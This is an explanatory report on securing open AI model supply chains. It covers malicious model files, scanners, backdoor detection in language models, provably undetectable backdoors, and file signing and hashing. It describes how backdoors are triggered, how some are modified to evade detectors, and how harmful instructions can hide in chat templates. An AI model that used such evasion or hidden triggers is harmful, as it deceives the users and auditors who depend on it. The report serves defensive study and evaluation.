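A sandbox limits what a model can do during a test, but it does not show whether the model is safe to use afterwards. Finding that out requires checking the files for harmful code and the weights for behaviour the maker has hidden. File scanners are already useful, although attackers can get past them. Backdoor detectors work well on some kinds of backdoor in experiments, but there is little evidence of how they would perform across a whole model hub.

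### Which files can run code

Loading a pickle file can run code because the file contains instructions for rebuilding a Python object as well as the object's data. One kind of instruction makes Python call a named function. Developers use it to recreate tables of weights, but an attacker can name a function that runs system commands. Python then runs the attacker's command while loading the file, before the user runs the model.

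Tensor-only formats leave out such instructions. A tensor is a grid of numbers, and a Safetensors file holds little besides tensors and their names and sizes. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) also describes GGUF as weight-only, but a GGUF file usually carries settings and a chat template too. The two Mir2k models were GGUF files with a Windows program hidden inside.

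A model repository can contain harmful code even if the weights are safe. Some new designs need their own Python code, which can be in files whose names suggest they contain only settings. Siddiq and colleagues show, for example, that DeepSeek-R1's configuration file is a Python program, which runs if the user has turned on `trust_remote_code`. An attacker could leave a popular model's weights untouched, add harmful code to its configuration file, and republish it as an improved version.

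Chat templates need a separate check because a scanner that looks for dangerous Python functions would miss a harmful instruction written in ordinary English, such as one telling the model to recommend a command. The simplest check is to compare the template with the original developer's version. Templates normally add markers that show who is speaking, and some add standard instructions, so a web address, a system command or a rule triggered by particular words in the user's message needs an explanation.

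The software that loads a model can also have flaws. In June, Underhill (2026, *Hugging Face Vulnerability Allows Remote Code Execution*) reported one that let malicious models run code.

### Scanning files and watching them load

Static scanners examine a file without loading the model. Most, including the PickleScan tool that Hugging Face uses, search for functions on a list of dangerous ones. This approach causes false alarms because many listed functions also have harmless uses, and it misses any unlisted harmful function. A tool called PickleBall instead determines which functions a software library needs to load its models and blocks all others.

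Another approach is to load the model in a closed environment and record what it does. ModelShield, a tool built by Ali and Case, does this on Linux. It gives the model an invented input of the right kind and records each request to the operating system, such as opening a file or connecting to another computer. Loading a harmless model can produce thousands of these requests, so ModelShield tracks which ones come from the model or any programs it starts, and compares those with 195 patterns of harmful behavior. For example, it raises an alarm if the model reads a private key and then sends a similar amount of data to an outside address, but not if it only reads the key.

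Ali and Case compared ModelShield with other tools on an existing collection of 84 malicious and 252 benign files.

| Tool | Method | Malicious files flagged | Benign files flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickleBall | Blocks unexpected functions | 84 (100%) | 51 (20%) |
| ModelAudit | Static scan | 82 (98%) | 91 (36%) |
| PickleScan | Static scan | 79 (94%) | 16 (6%) |
| ModelScan | Static scan | 75 (89%) | 16 (6%) |
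| ModelShield | Watches the model run | 47 (56%) | 0 (0%) |

ModelShield missed 37 files, but that count overstates how much harmful code it failed to detect. In 23 of the files, the code ran but did nothing harmful, and most of these only printed a message. Four files failed because of errors or missing parts, and one contained no malicious code. Five needed software that was not installed, and ModelShield detected all five once it was.

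The last four misses are more worrying because their code was written for Windows. The fake Privacy Filter and the Mir2k models also attacked Windows computers, so a tool that monitors models only on Linux could miss some of the threats that have reached users.

The absence of false alarms across 252 files is a strong result, but the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2 percent. Watching a model run does not guarantee few false alarms. DynaHug, another tool that watches models run, flagged all 336 files.

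Attackers can disguise malicious code to evade scanners. Ali and Case tested four static scanners against 29 published ways of doing this, and none caught all 29. ModelShield, which monitors what code does when it runs, caught them all because the disguises didn't change the code's behaviour. However, it would miss code that stayed inactive during the test.

Ali and Case also scanned 145,000 models uploaded to three hubs between March 25 and May 5, 2026. ModelShield found 41 malicious models, all among the 105,000 from Hugging Face. Two were real malware, and the rest were probably tests or demonstrations. One was the fake Qwen2 model from March, which had 108 downloads. The other was disguised as an adapter, and it collected information about the computer and its user accounts and sent it to outside servers.

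The static scanners detected between 29 and 93 percent of the 41 models. This comparison favors ModelShield, because it includes only models that ModelShield had found. For a fairer test, Ali and Case ran all the static scanners on 10,000 of the models and checked every alarm by hand. Eight models were malicious, and ModelShield had caught five of them.

By August 19, ModelShield had scanned another 224,164 models on Hugging Face and found 105 more malicious ones, again including two pieces of real malware. It detected one within an hour of upload, when the model already had 126 downloads. It detected the other, a fake Llama model that stole credentials and gave the attacker remote access, after three hours.

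A typical scan takes about 12 seconds, and one machine can check roughly 4,900 models a day. At that rate, checking all 3.27 million public repositories on Hugging Face would take one machine nearly two years, but a hundred machines could finish in a week. Hubs could therefore monitor every new model as it loads, although static scanners would still be useful for code that does not run during the test.

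### Searching for a backdoor's trigger

None of these tools would find harmful behavior that someone had trained into the weights. The most direct way to find a backdoor is to look for the input that triggers it, but there are far too many possible inputs to try. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Many models have more than 32,000 tokens to choose from, which allows over 10²² sequences of just five tokens.

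Microsoft researchers found a way to shorten the search. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, noticed that models with backdoors often memorize the examples that taught them the harmful behavior. Their scanner gets a model to produce 510 pieces of text that may contain such examples, and picks out phrases that keep recurring. It then adds pieces of these phrases to ordinary questions and looks for three signs of a trigger:

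- The model processes the phrase almost separately from the rest of the question.
- The model's answers become less varied.
- The answers differ sharply from those the model gives without the phrase.

The scanner often needs to find only part of the trigger. In one very small model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 41 models with backdoors that made them repeat a fixed sentence. It detected 36 of them, or 88 percent, and flagged none of 13 clean models. It also found five of six backdoors that made models write insecure code, which is a harder task because the harmful answers vary.

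The scanner assumes that the attacker trained the model on poisoned examples, that the model memorized them, and that the trigger is a fixed phrase. These assumptions do not always hold. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) found only weak signs of memorization in their own backdoored model. The scanner also needs a way to recognize harmful answers. Bullwinkel and colleagues used a security checker for the code, but other kinds of harm would need other tests. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner requires the model's files and may miss some types of backdoor, and recommends using it as one of several defenses.

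*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of searching for triggers on about 800 backdoored models, assuming a defender who knows what kind of harm to look for but has no training data and no clean copy of the model. Three methods that gradually adjust text until it produces the harmful behaviour never found the planted trigger. Instead, they found jailbreaks, which are text that gets a model to ignore its safety training whether or not it has a backdoor.

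A simpler method tried about 24,000 tokens one at a time and ranked them by attack success rate. The trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17. However, the researchers had put the trigger on the list of candidates, so the result shows that a defender who happens to try the right token will often recognize it, which is easier than finding it. Trying every pair of those tokens would require 576 million tests.

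Some backdoors have no trigger phrase. In one group of ToxScreen models, the harmful behavior appeared whenever the conversation turned to a particular person. The phishing links in the TrojanClimb experiments depended on the task. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work out triggers based on meaning, starting from a known harmful behavior. They succeeded with simple backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

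Hughes and colleagues also found a possible warning sign in ordinary test scores. Adding a backdoor changed average accuracy on four benchmarks by no more than about 2.5 percentage points, but scores on one of them, TruthfulQA, moved by up to 10 points, rising with some backdoors and falling with others. Leaderboard operators could look for such shifts, but the researchers measured them against a clean model with otherwise identical training, which an operator would rarely have.

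### Inspecting a model's internal activity

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. A backdoor may leave unusual patterns in these activations even if nobody has seen the harmful answer it produces.

To look for such patterns, Haselhorst and colleagues take a public model that they assume is clean and train it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, so the second model learns the suspect model's normal processing but not its hidden behaviour. The researchers then give both models new prompts and look for those on which the two models' activations differ most.

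The method can point to a backdoor without using its exact trigger. One of their models quoted the villain Voldemort when a user was obsessively enthusiastic about Harry Potter, and milder remarks about the books also produced unusual activations. An investigator who saw several such prompts near the top of the list would know to test the model further on Harry Potter.

The team ranked 518 groups of prompts for each suspect model and scored how well the ten highest-ranked groups pointed to the backdoor. A perfect ranking would score 1 and a random one about 0.01 to 0.02. Eight backdoored models scored between 0.30 and 0.74. This is much better than chance, but the researchers had deliberately included a few groups of prompts related to the triggers. An investigator who doesn't know what to look for might not have any such prompts.

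An unusual pattern also does not prove an attack. The method detected political censorship in an official version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, which some users would want to know about but is not a backdoor planted by an outsider.

A model's internal activity is easier to study when a backdoor's trigger is known. Two teams examined Gaperon, a family of models whose makers deliberately gave them a harmless backdoor that switches the output language. One of the studies, *LLM Forensics* (2026), broke the activations into simpler features and found some that responded to the trigger. Turning off selected features suppressed the language switch. This method is useful for understanding or disabling a known backdoor, but the result does not show that the features would stand out to someone who did not know the trigger.

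*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) suggests that examining a model's activations might not reveal a backdoor. After the trigger, when the model was about to switch from English to French, detectors trained to recognize languages still classified its activations as English through most of the later layers. A defender looking for signs of French would have missed the backdoor.

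### Comparing a derivative with its base

Many models on hubs are derivatives, so a defender can often compare a suspect model with the one it came from. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) tested several ways of doing this on backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B.

Their best method subtracts the base model's weights from the derivative's and finds the main directions in which fine-tuning changed them. It then translates each direction into a ranked list of tokens. If someone had trained a model to mention whales, "whale" should appear near the top. The method placed a token related to the backdoor among its first ten in 11 of 12 tests. Six of the 12 used backdoors modified to evade some kinds of detection.

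The researchers knew which tokens to look for, so their result does not show that the method would detect 11 of 12 backdoors in practice. A real investigator would have to read the lists and decide which tokens seemed suspicious. A legitimate derivative made for marine biologists would also have "whale" near the top of its list.

To see how often harmless training looks suspicious, Petrowitsch and colleagues trained clean models on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. A related trigger-search method ranked the trigger just as high in a clean model as in a backdoored one. The lists therefore show which words the model learned to recognize during fine-tuning, and the investigator still has to check whether a suspicious word changes the model's behavior.

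Methods that compared the two models' outputs or activations worked well on unmodified backdoors but failed on some modified ones. Other modifications defeated methods that compared weights, and no method worked against both kinds of modification. Haselhorst and colleagues did better against an attacker who tried to hide from their detector, perhaps because they used prompts close to the trigger rather than only ordinary text. Hiding a backdoor can also weaken it. When Hughes and colleagues trained backdoors to be less visible, those that made models answer harmful requests mostly stopped working, but several that made models write negative answers still worked.

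All these comparisons assume that the base model is public and clean. If the original developer added the backdoor, both models would contain it, and comparing them might not reveal it. The defender also has to know which model is the base, so the comparison is harder if the maker hides or misstates it.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better detectors will not solve the whole problem. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that no efficient test can find certain backdoors if some widely accepted cryptographic assumptions hold. An efficient test is one whose running time does not grow explosively with the size of the problem. Their two main results differ in what the defender can see.

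An attacker can add a backdoor to any classifier so that a defender who can only send inputs and read outputs cannot detect it, assuming secure digital signatures exist. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check. The altered model checks each input for a valid signature and misbehaves when it finds one. The defender would have to forge a signature to find an input on which the altered model differs from the original. A defender who can examine the model itself might notice the part that checks signatures, so this result matters more for models behind an API than for downloadable ones.

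Their other result holds even when defenders have all the weights and the training data, but only for much simpler models. In the main example, the training method chooses the first layer's weights at random and then trains only the final layer. The attacker instead chooses first-layer weights that only look random, and otherwise trains the model honestly. Distinguishing these weights from truly random ones would require solving a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is too hard for any efficient program.

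The two proofs rule out a scanner that works on every possible model, so a clean scan is evidence only against the kinds of backdoor that the scanner can find. But neither proof shows that backdoors in today's language models are undetectable when the defender has the weights. Bullwinkel and colleagues found most of the ones they tested, and attackers who use ordinary fine-tuning probably leave some trace.

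### The July 2026 backdoor challenge

In July 2026, the security company Vulcora challenged the public to find a backdoor that it said existing scanners had missed. *A public $51.2K backdoor-recovery challenge* offered seven models, all made from a small open model with 135 million parameters. One was a teaching example that revealed its backdoor when given a published prompt, five were decoys, and one had a backdoor triggered by a secret sentence. To win, someone had to find that exact sentence. Vulcora advertised a prize of $51,200 and published a cryptographic fingerprint of the answer beforehand so that it could not change the answer later.

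Vulcora published the answer on schedule in late July and announced in a headline that the backdoored model had been the "least" suspicious of the seven. It is unclear whether anyone found the trigger before then.

The company said every published scanner it could run on these models had missed the backdoor, and some had rated a clean model as more suspicious. A reader replying to ArianVR in *Backdoor Challenge Announcement* argued that a scanner like that is worse than none because it gives people false confidence. But a scanner that ranked the models at random would put at least one of the five decoys above the backdoored model five times out of six. Rating a clean model as more suspicious is therefore weak evidence that scanners are actively misleading, though it fits the claim that they were no better than guessing.

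Vulcora offers its own detection product, Protora, so it has an interest in showing that other scanners fail. The backdoor was also unusual because, according to Vulcora, it had no learned statistical signature. This suggests that the company built it directly into the weights instead of training the model on poisoned examples. If so, Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner would have had nothing to recover, because it depends on memorized examples.

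According to Vulcora's *protora-mbd-challenge-3*, the backdoor works only when the model runs at 32-bit precision. Most people run language models at 16 bits or fewer, which would disable it. Each model also took up about 861 megabytes, although 135 million weights need only about 540 megabytes at 32 bits. Someone comparing the files with the original might have noticed the difference, but it would not have revealed which model had the hidden trigger, because all seven were about the same size.

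Participants had some success in another challenge, in which the trading firm Jane Street hid backdoors in three much larger language models. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* describes how one participant identified some of the triggers by analyzing the models' internals, after an approach based on prompts and activations had failed. Each model had 671 billion parameters, too many for most people to run. Even with a good method, a small leaderboard might not be able to afford to inspect its largest entries this closely.

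### How rare backdoors produce false alarms

When compromised models are rare, most of a scanner's alarms can be false even if the scanner is good. Ali and Case ran static scanners on 10,000 models. The scanners flagged 565, but only eight were malicious, so someone had to examine about 70 flagged models for each malicious one.

A backdoor detector would face the same problem. Suppose that a hub scans 100,000 models, that one in 1,000 is poisoned, and that the detector catches 90 percent of poisoned models and wrongly flags 1 percent of clean ones. There are then 100 poisoned models, and the detector catches 90 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 clean models. The chance that a flagged model is really poisoned is

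90 / (90 + 999) = 8.3 percent

The detector classifies 99 percent of the models correctly, but more than nine in ten of its alarms are false. The share of false alarms depends heavily on how common poisoned models are, which nobody knows. The table shows results for the same detector, changing only the assumed proportion of poisoned models.

| Share of models poisoned | Poisoned models caught | Clean models flagged | Alarms that are correct |
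|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 900 | 990 | 48% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90 | 999 | 8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |

A false alarm rate of 1 percent may also be optimistic. Bullwinkel and colleagues had no false alarms on 13 clean models, but a scanner that wrongly flags 20 percent of clean models would still pass 13 in a row about 5 percent of the time. With a 20 percent false alarm rate, the hub would wrongly flag about 20,000 models. Researchers would need to test hundreds of clean models, including many honest derivatives, to show that a detector is accurate enough for a hub.

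Running a different detector on the flagged models would help. If it were equally accurate and its errors were unrelated to the first detector's, it would flag 81 of the 90 poisoned models and only about 10 of the 999 clean ones, so nearly nine in ten of the remaining alarms would be correct. But real detectors often rely on similar signs, so they are likely to share some errors.

False alarms are much less of a burden for a leaderboard operator who checks only the 20 highest-ranked models. With a 1 percent false alarm rate, the operator has about an 18 percent chance of flagging at least one clean model, and can investigate each alarm by hand.

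## Choosing, verifying and running a ranked model

Someone choosing a model needs to check only a few candidates and controls the computer that will run it. Nobody can yet show that a model has no backdoor, so much of their protection comes from knowing exactly whose files they have and limiting the damage those files could do.

### From a rank to a particular set of files

A high rank is a good reason to try a model but weak evidence that it is safe. Scores near the top are often so close that a user loses little by choosing the fourth-placed model from a well-known developer over the second-placed one from an unknown developer.

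The adopter then has to find the files that earned the rank. Following a link from the leaderboard or the developer's website is safer than searching a hub by name, because a search can lead to an imitation. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) cites attacks in which people made their models look like Llama or like the work of a reputable organization. A convincing page is weak evidence that a model is genuine, as the fake Privacy Filter showed. But its uploader could not use OpenAI's account name, so adopters should compare the account name on the model's page, character by character, with the one on the developer's website.

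A model downloaded from the correct account can still be compromised. Researchers cited by Meiklejohn and colleagues found 1,681 leaked Hugging Face access tokens, which attackers could have used to upload models under other people's names. Some maintainers can change hundreds of models, so one stolen token could affect many users.

If a developer gives up an account name and the hub lets someone else register it, the new owner can upload files to the address that old programs and leaderboard entries still use. Anyone returning to an old model should check that its developer still links to that address. Programs that request a specific old version have some protection, because the new owner's repository would not contain that version and the download would fail.

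The adopter of a derivative model also needs to know its base model. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) reports that, in the metadata of 1.92 million models on Hugging Face, 29.6 percent declared a base model and 7.1 percent declared their training datasets. A missing declaration may mean that the model is original or that the uploader left the field blank. Uploaders can also declare a false base to benefit from its reputation. An ordinary fine-tuned model has the same layer sizes as its base, so different sizes are a reason to doubt the claim. Matching sizes are weak evidence that the model is safe, because an attacker can start from the real base and poison it.

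If the original developer publishes a version that fits the adopter's hardware, that version is usually the better choice. A stranger's version may be just as good, but it adds another account that someone could take over and another set of changes to check. The adopter can also quantize the original weights with llama.cpp, a free program that makes GGUF files on an ordinary processor. Doing so avoids relying on a stranger but does not protect against an original developer who trained the model to become harmful when quantized.

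### What hashes, versions and signatures prove

Once adopters have found the files, they can use several kinds of evidence to check their provenance.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| File hash | Two copies are identical | Whether either copy is safe |
| Fixed version | The adopter gets the same files every time | Whether those files were safe to begin with |
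| Digital signature | Which key or account signed the files | Whether the signer is honest, or a thief |
| Signed statement of origin | How the signer claims to have made the model | Whether the claim is true |
| Component inventory | Which parts the maker has declared | Whether the list is complete and accurate |

A **file hash** is a short code calculated from a file's contents. The widely used SHA-256 method produces a 64-character hash, and changing any part of the file changes the hash. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash.

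Model files can be very large, so Meiklejohn and colleagues wrote software that can split each file into chunks, hash every chunk, and then hash the list of results:

file hash = H(H(C₁) ‖ H(C₂) ‖ … ‖ H(Cₙ))

H is the hash function, C₁ to Cₙ are the chunks, and ‖ means joining the results. On a powerful server, hashing this way took about one second for the 30 gigabytes of Llama 3.1 8B and 32 minutes for the 2,276 gigabytes of Llama 3.1 405B. The result differs from an ordinary SHA-256 hash of the same file, so the publisher and the adopter have to use the same method.

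Adopters should get the hash from somewhere other than the model's page, because someone who takes over the account can replace both the file and its hash. Nesbitt (2026) points out in *Signing is for the bad days* that a saved hash can show that a file has not changed since the hash was saved, but not that it was ever the right file.

A model hub keeps a history of each repository and gives every version an identifier. Pinning a download to one version stops the model from changing without the adopter noticing, but the adopter then has to switch to a newer version to get any fixes.

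According to Nguyen and colleagues, Hugging Face's documentation recommends pinning. It also advises developers to use trusted sources, review the repository's code, and do a dry run to see what they would download. The loading software does not enforce this advice, and the researchers found no mechanism that ties a model's name to a verified hash.

**Digital signatures.** Hugging Face has long let publishers sign their uploads with a private key, but studies from 2023 and 2024 found that publishers had signed fewer than 2 percent of models. One obstacle is that publishers have to keep their private keys safe for years.

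Sigstore, a free signing service for open-source software, avoids this by using temporary keys. Meiklejohn and colleagues adapted it for models:

1. The publisher logs in through an identity provider such as Google or Microsoft.
2. Sigstore issues a certificate that links this identity to a temporary key. The certificate typically lasts about ten minutes.
3. The publisher signs the model's hash and no longer needs the key.
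4. Sigstore adds the signature to a public log that anyone can inspect and nobody can quietly edit.
5. The publisher uploads the signature, the certificate and proof of the log entry with the model.

The adopter's software recalculates the model's hash and checks it against the signature. The adopter also enters the signer's expected identity and its provider, as shown in the example commands in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*. A valid signature alone is not enough, because an attacker can sign a compromised model with their own account.

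The log also lets honest publishers watch for signatures they did not make, which may be their first sign that someone has stolen their login. And it makes it harder for a hub to give one user a different version of a model from everyone else's.

Meiklejohn and colleagues argue that models need this protection now because attacks have already begun. They compare the situation with earlier security failures. In 2011, attackers broke into DigiNotar, a company that vouched for the identity of websites. Public logs of the certificates that browsers check were introduced later. The 2020 attack on the software company SolarWinds led to Sigstore.

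The researchers also consider the objection that signing is premature or adds too much overhead. In their tests, signing added about half a second to the time needed for hashing, and checking a signature added about six milliseconds. This is a convincing answer on overhead, but it does not show that adopters will check signatures. The researchers acknowledge that a signature alone does not show what a model does or how it was made.

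Someone who steals a publisher's login can also produce valid signatures. Sigstore's certificates are short-lived to limit the damage, but *No, not RSA-2048* describes a flaw, discovered by the software security company Chainguard, that turned a single stolen login token into permanent signing access.

A signature also protects only the files it covers. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) notes that developers often sign the weights but not the templates and configuration files, which an attacker can change. Signing the whole package and checking the signature when the model runs would have blocked the attack in that paper.

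**Signed statements of origin.** In a provenance attestation, a publisher or an automated build service can sign a statement about how it made a file. For ordinary software, the statement typically identifies the source code, its exact version and the build process (Nesbitt 2026, *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries*). Another kind of attestation records only who uploaded the file, so adopters should check which kind they have.

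Google (2023) proposed using SLSA, a standard for statements about how software was built, with models because signatures leave many questions unanswered. Such a statement could identify a model's training code and data. But if the publisher writes the statement, signing it does not make it true. A statement from an independent build service is stronger evidence, though an attacker who takes over the build process can still produce a harmful model with an accurate statement.

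Many developers will not publish their training data. Meiklejohn and colleagues suggest that they instead publish a cryptographic commitment to it, a short code that fixes the contents without revealing them. The developer could later prove that an item was or was not in the committed data. A leaderboard operator might use such proofs to check whether the data included a test question, although this would not detect paraphrased questions.

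Quantization creates a particular problem for signatures. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, describe a quantized file as the result of a conversion with several inputs:

Q = T(W, θ, C, M; E)

Q is the quantized file and T is the conversion that produces it. W is the full-precision weights, θ is the precision chosen for each part, and C is calibration data, which helps the software decide which weights to preserve most accurately. M covers the chat template and other settings, and E is the software and computer used for the conversion. The original developer's signature on W does not cover Q. The person who made Q can sign it, but this proves only who signed it, not that Q is faithful to W.

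Liu and Tsai propose that this person sign a list of all the inputs. Independent volunteers could then repeat the conversion, so that users would not have to, and record in a public log whether they got the same file. The Linux distribution Debian has made more than 96 percent of its packages reproducible in a similar way, so the idea is practical for ordinary software.

**Component inventories.** An inventory of a model's parts, often called an AI bill of materials, can list its base model, datasets, software and licenses. *AI-BOM at Admission* (Mikhalev, 2026) describes a computer cluster that used an inventory to reject a validly signed model because of its license. If someone later finds a backdoor in a base model, a company can search its inventories for every system that uses a derivative. However, a false declaration of the base model would make the inventory wrong.

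### Signing in 2026

Signing tools have improved much faster than everyday checking. In April 2025, Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) announced a free tool from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*. The project's leaders came from Google, Nvidia and HiddenLayer. The tool supports any model format and lets publishers use Sigstore or manage their own keys, according to its OpenSSF project page. In June, OpenSSF (2025) released a common format so that different companies' tools could read the same signatures.

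Some large publishers and hubs have adopted the format. Nvidia signs the models in its catalog, and an OpenSSF case study describes bringing signing to Kaggle, Google's hub for models and datasets. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), covers building tamper-proof records.

Adopters have less support, and *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that they still have to set up their own checks on downloaded models. The software company Red Hat ships a tool that can verify a model before it starts on a cluster, but administrators have to label the programs they want it to check.

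The figure of under 2 percent for Hugging Face predates these tools, and no newer count seems to exist. Adopters should expect many models to have no signature, so a missing one is weak evidence of a problem. But a signature that fails verification is a good reason to stop until someone explains the failure.

### Publishing the hashes of the tested files

The Open LLM Leaderboard listed the version of each repository it tested, but a version identifier is useful only within its own repository. If a leaderboard also published the hash of every file it loaded, including configuration files and the chat template, users could check whether copies from other hubs or a company's own backups match the files it tested.

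Adopters would download the files, calculate their hashes and compare them with the leaderboard's list. If all the hashes matched, they would have the files that earned the score. If any differed, they should treat the model as untested until someone explained the difference. Adopters who made this comparison would notice if an attacker had submitted a clean model and later replaced it.

The operator should sign the list so that people can also check copies of it on other sites. The operator should also publish the precision and software it used, because identical files can behave differently once a user's software quantizes them. All this would take little work. Hashing an eight-billion-parameter model takes seconds on a large server, far less time than running most benchmarks.

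Hashes would not help when an arena reaches a model through an API. The developer could provide them, but the arena's operator never sees the files, so it could not confirm that the API was running the hashed files.

Quantized derivatives would not match the original model's hashes, which would correctly warn users that the score belongs to different files. Since so many people use these derivatives, operators could test the most popular ones and list them separately. None of this would reveal poisoning, because if the operator had tested a poisoned model, a match would confirm only that the adopter had the same one.

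### Testing the model and limiting its access

Adopters can often learn more from testing a model on a few hundred examples of their own work than from its public score. They should test with the same files, precision and software they plan to use. They should judge the quality of the answers and also check them for links, commands, brand names or opinions that do not belong.

If none of 300 answers contains an unexpected link, the true rate of such answers is probably below 1 percent. At just under 1 percent, a service that writes 1,000 summaries a day could still send out nearly ten harmful ones. A backdoor with a rare trigger could also pass far more than 300 ordinary tests. Adopters therefore need to limit what a model can do even if it passes.

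Nguyen and colleagues examined public code that used models flagged as unsafe and found 533 places where loading a file could run hidden code. In 261 of these, the developer had omitted or turned off an available safeguard, and in the other 272 the loading function had none.

Safetensors files avoid this problem, provided the adopter also leaves `trust_remote_code` off. Düzgün notes that the standard Safetensors loader also rejects a file with extra data after the weights, which is where the Mir2k attacker hid a program in GGUF files. Models in either format can still have a harmful chat template.

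In *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI*, Verma and Patel recommend treating every downloaded model as untrusted and running it in isolation. They wrote the article for Trend Micro, which sells security software, but following this advice does not require its products. For example, a model that summarizes reviews needs access to the reviews but not to passwords or the internet.

Simple rules can also block some harm without detecting the backdoor. A filter that removes web addresses from summaries would have stopped the phishing links in the TrojanClimb experiment, but not a model that describes one company's products unfairly. Agents are harder to restrict because they need tools to do their work, but an adopter can give them a separate account with few permissions and require a person to approve risky commands.

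Adopters should also plan how to withdraw the model. In *Securing the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) collected 312,868 security discussions from Hugging Face and GitHub, studied 753 of them closely, and found few concrete fixes for problems in models and data. An adopter who discovers a backdoor will therefore probably have to replace the model instead of repairing it, and replacing it is much easier if the previous model is still available.

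A record of hashes and versions helps adopters tell whether a security warning applies to them. Stored copies of a poisoned model's answers can help them find the people it affected. If a malicious file has run, they should replace every password and key it could have read, because deleting the file does not protect credentials that were already stolen. A hub may remove a model without warning the people who use it, so adopters should check the model's original page regularly.

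### Official guidance

Official guidance mostly supports the same precautions. In its AI Risk Management Framework, NIST asks organizations to monitor the pre-trained models they use and to have a way to switch off a system that does not behave as intended. OWASP, a nonprofit software security group, lists supply-chain weaknesses in its Top 10 for LLM Applications and recommends using models from verifiable sources and checking their signatures and hashes. It also maintains CycloneDX, a format for component inventories.

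MITRE, a US nonprofit research organization, maintains ATLAS, a catalog of techniques for attacking AI systems. Verma and Patel recommend using it to plan for attacks and design tests. ATLAS can help a security team decide what to look for, but it does not certify that a particular model is safe.

### A quantized model from a stranger

Suppose a small team wants to run a model on an office server to summarize customer reviews. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B ranks highly among small models, but the full-precision version is too large for the server. The team finds a 4-bit GGUF copy uploaded by the Hugging Face user bartowski.

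The team and its circumstances are invented, but the repository is real, and nothing suggests that its files are harmful. Liu and Tsai, who used it in their experiments, found that its page identifies the version of llama.cpp that bartowski used, and that the repository includes a full-precision file and the calibration data. Only 19 of the 198 popular GGUF repositories they examined identified the version of llama.cpp, and none fully recorded the software and computer settings used for the conversion.

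The table shows the team's early decisions, assuming that its checks turn up nothing suspicious.

| Evidence | Decision | Reason to stop |
|---|---|---|
| The leaderboard tested Alibaba's full-precision files | Treat the 4-bit copy as untested | The original files are no longer available |
| Alibaba's website links to the original model, which bartowski's page gives as the base | Continue | The uploader's name imitates Alibaba's |
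| Alibaba offers no version in the format the team needs | Consider bartowski's copy | A suitable official version exists, so the team uses that |
| The chat template matches Alibaba's | Pin this version and save its hashes | The template contains an unexplained command or web address |
| A scan finds no data after the weights | Try to reproduce the file | The file contains unexplained extra data |

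The team could scan the model with gguf-radar, a free tool that Düzgün describes. It looks for hidden data and harmful templates without running the model, and can rebuild the file without them, leaving the weights unchanged.

The team then tries to reproduce the 4-bit file from bartowski's full-precision one. Liu and Tsai counted how many of the model's 441 tensors came out identical.

| Computer and settings | Using only the page's information and calibration data | After also copying each tensor's precision |
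|---|---|---|
| Intel or AMD type of processor | 341 | 441 |
| Apple M4, default settings | 184 | 252 |
| Apple M4, with one rounding setting changed | 341 | 441 |

On an Intel or AMD machine, 100 tensors would not match on the team's first attempt. The cause is harmless, though the mismatches might look like tampering. The page gives only the name of a standard preset, but bartowski stored some parts of the model at higher precision than that preset does. The GGUF file lists the precision of every tensor, and once the team copies these settings, all 441 match.

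The remaining differences on the Apple computer come from rounding. By default, it combines a multiplication and an addition into one step and rounds once, while the other machine rounds after each operation. These tiny differences can change which 4-bit values the software produces. In a test on another Qwen model, changing the setting had no clear effect on quality.

A complete match shows that bartowski's 4-bit weights are a faithful conversion of the full-precision file in the same repository. The team still has to check that the full-precision file was made from Alibaba's weights. Liu and Tsai tried this check on an older model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and reproduced bartowski's full-precision file exactly from Alibaba's weights.

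Calibration data is harder to verify. Liu and Tsai tried to recreate it for the smaller Qwen3.5-0.8B from the same text. None of the 186 sets of values matched exactly, but the typical difference was about 0.006 percent. Using their version changed 141 of the model's 335 tensors. The team can confirm which calibration data bartowski used, but not that it is harmless. It could avoid relying on that data by making its own or using none, which might slightly reduce quality.

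By this point, the team has made a working 4-bit model and no longer needs bartowski's copy. Converting Alibaba's weights directly and using the result is sensible. Comparing every tensor is more useful for someone who wants to publish the findings.

The attempt to reproduce a file could also fail for innocent reasons. Liu and Tsai tried six configurations but could not reproduce bartowski's 4-bit version of the older Qwen2.5-7B, matching at best 170 of its 339 tensors. The llama.cpp release involved adapts its calculations to the processor, and they did not know which processor bartowski had used. A mismatch like this is weak evidence of tampering, but a team that could not explain it should stop and use its own conversion.

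Making its own copy protects the team from a dishonest uploader but not from a backdoor in Alibaba's weights, which would survive the conversion. The team therefore tests its 4-bit model on 300 old reviews and compares the summaries with those from the full-precision model, run on a rented machine. An unexplained link, or a repeated change in how the summaries describe one company, would be a reason to stop.

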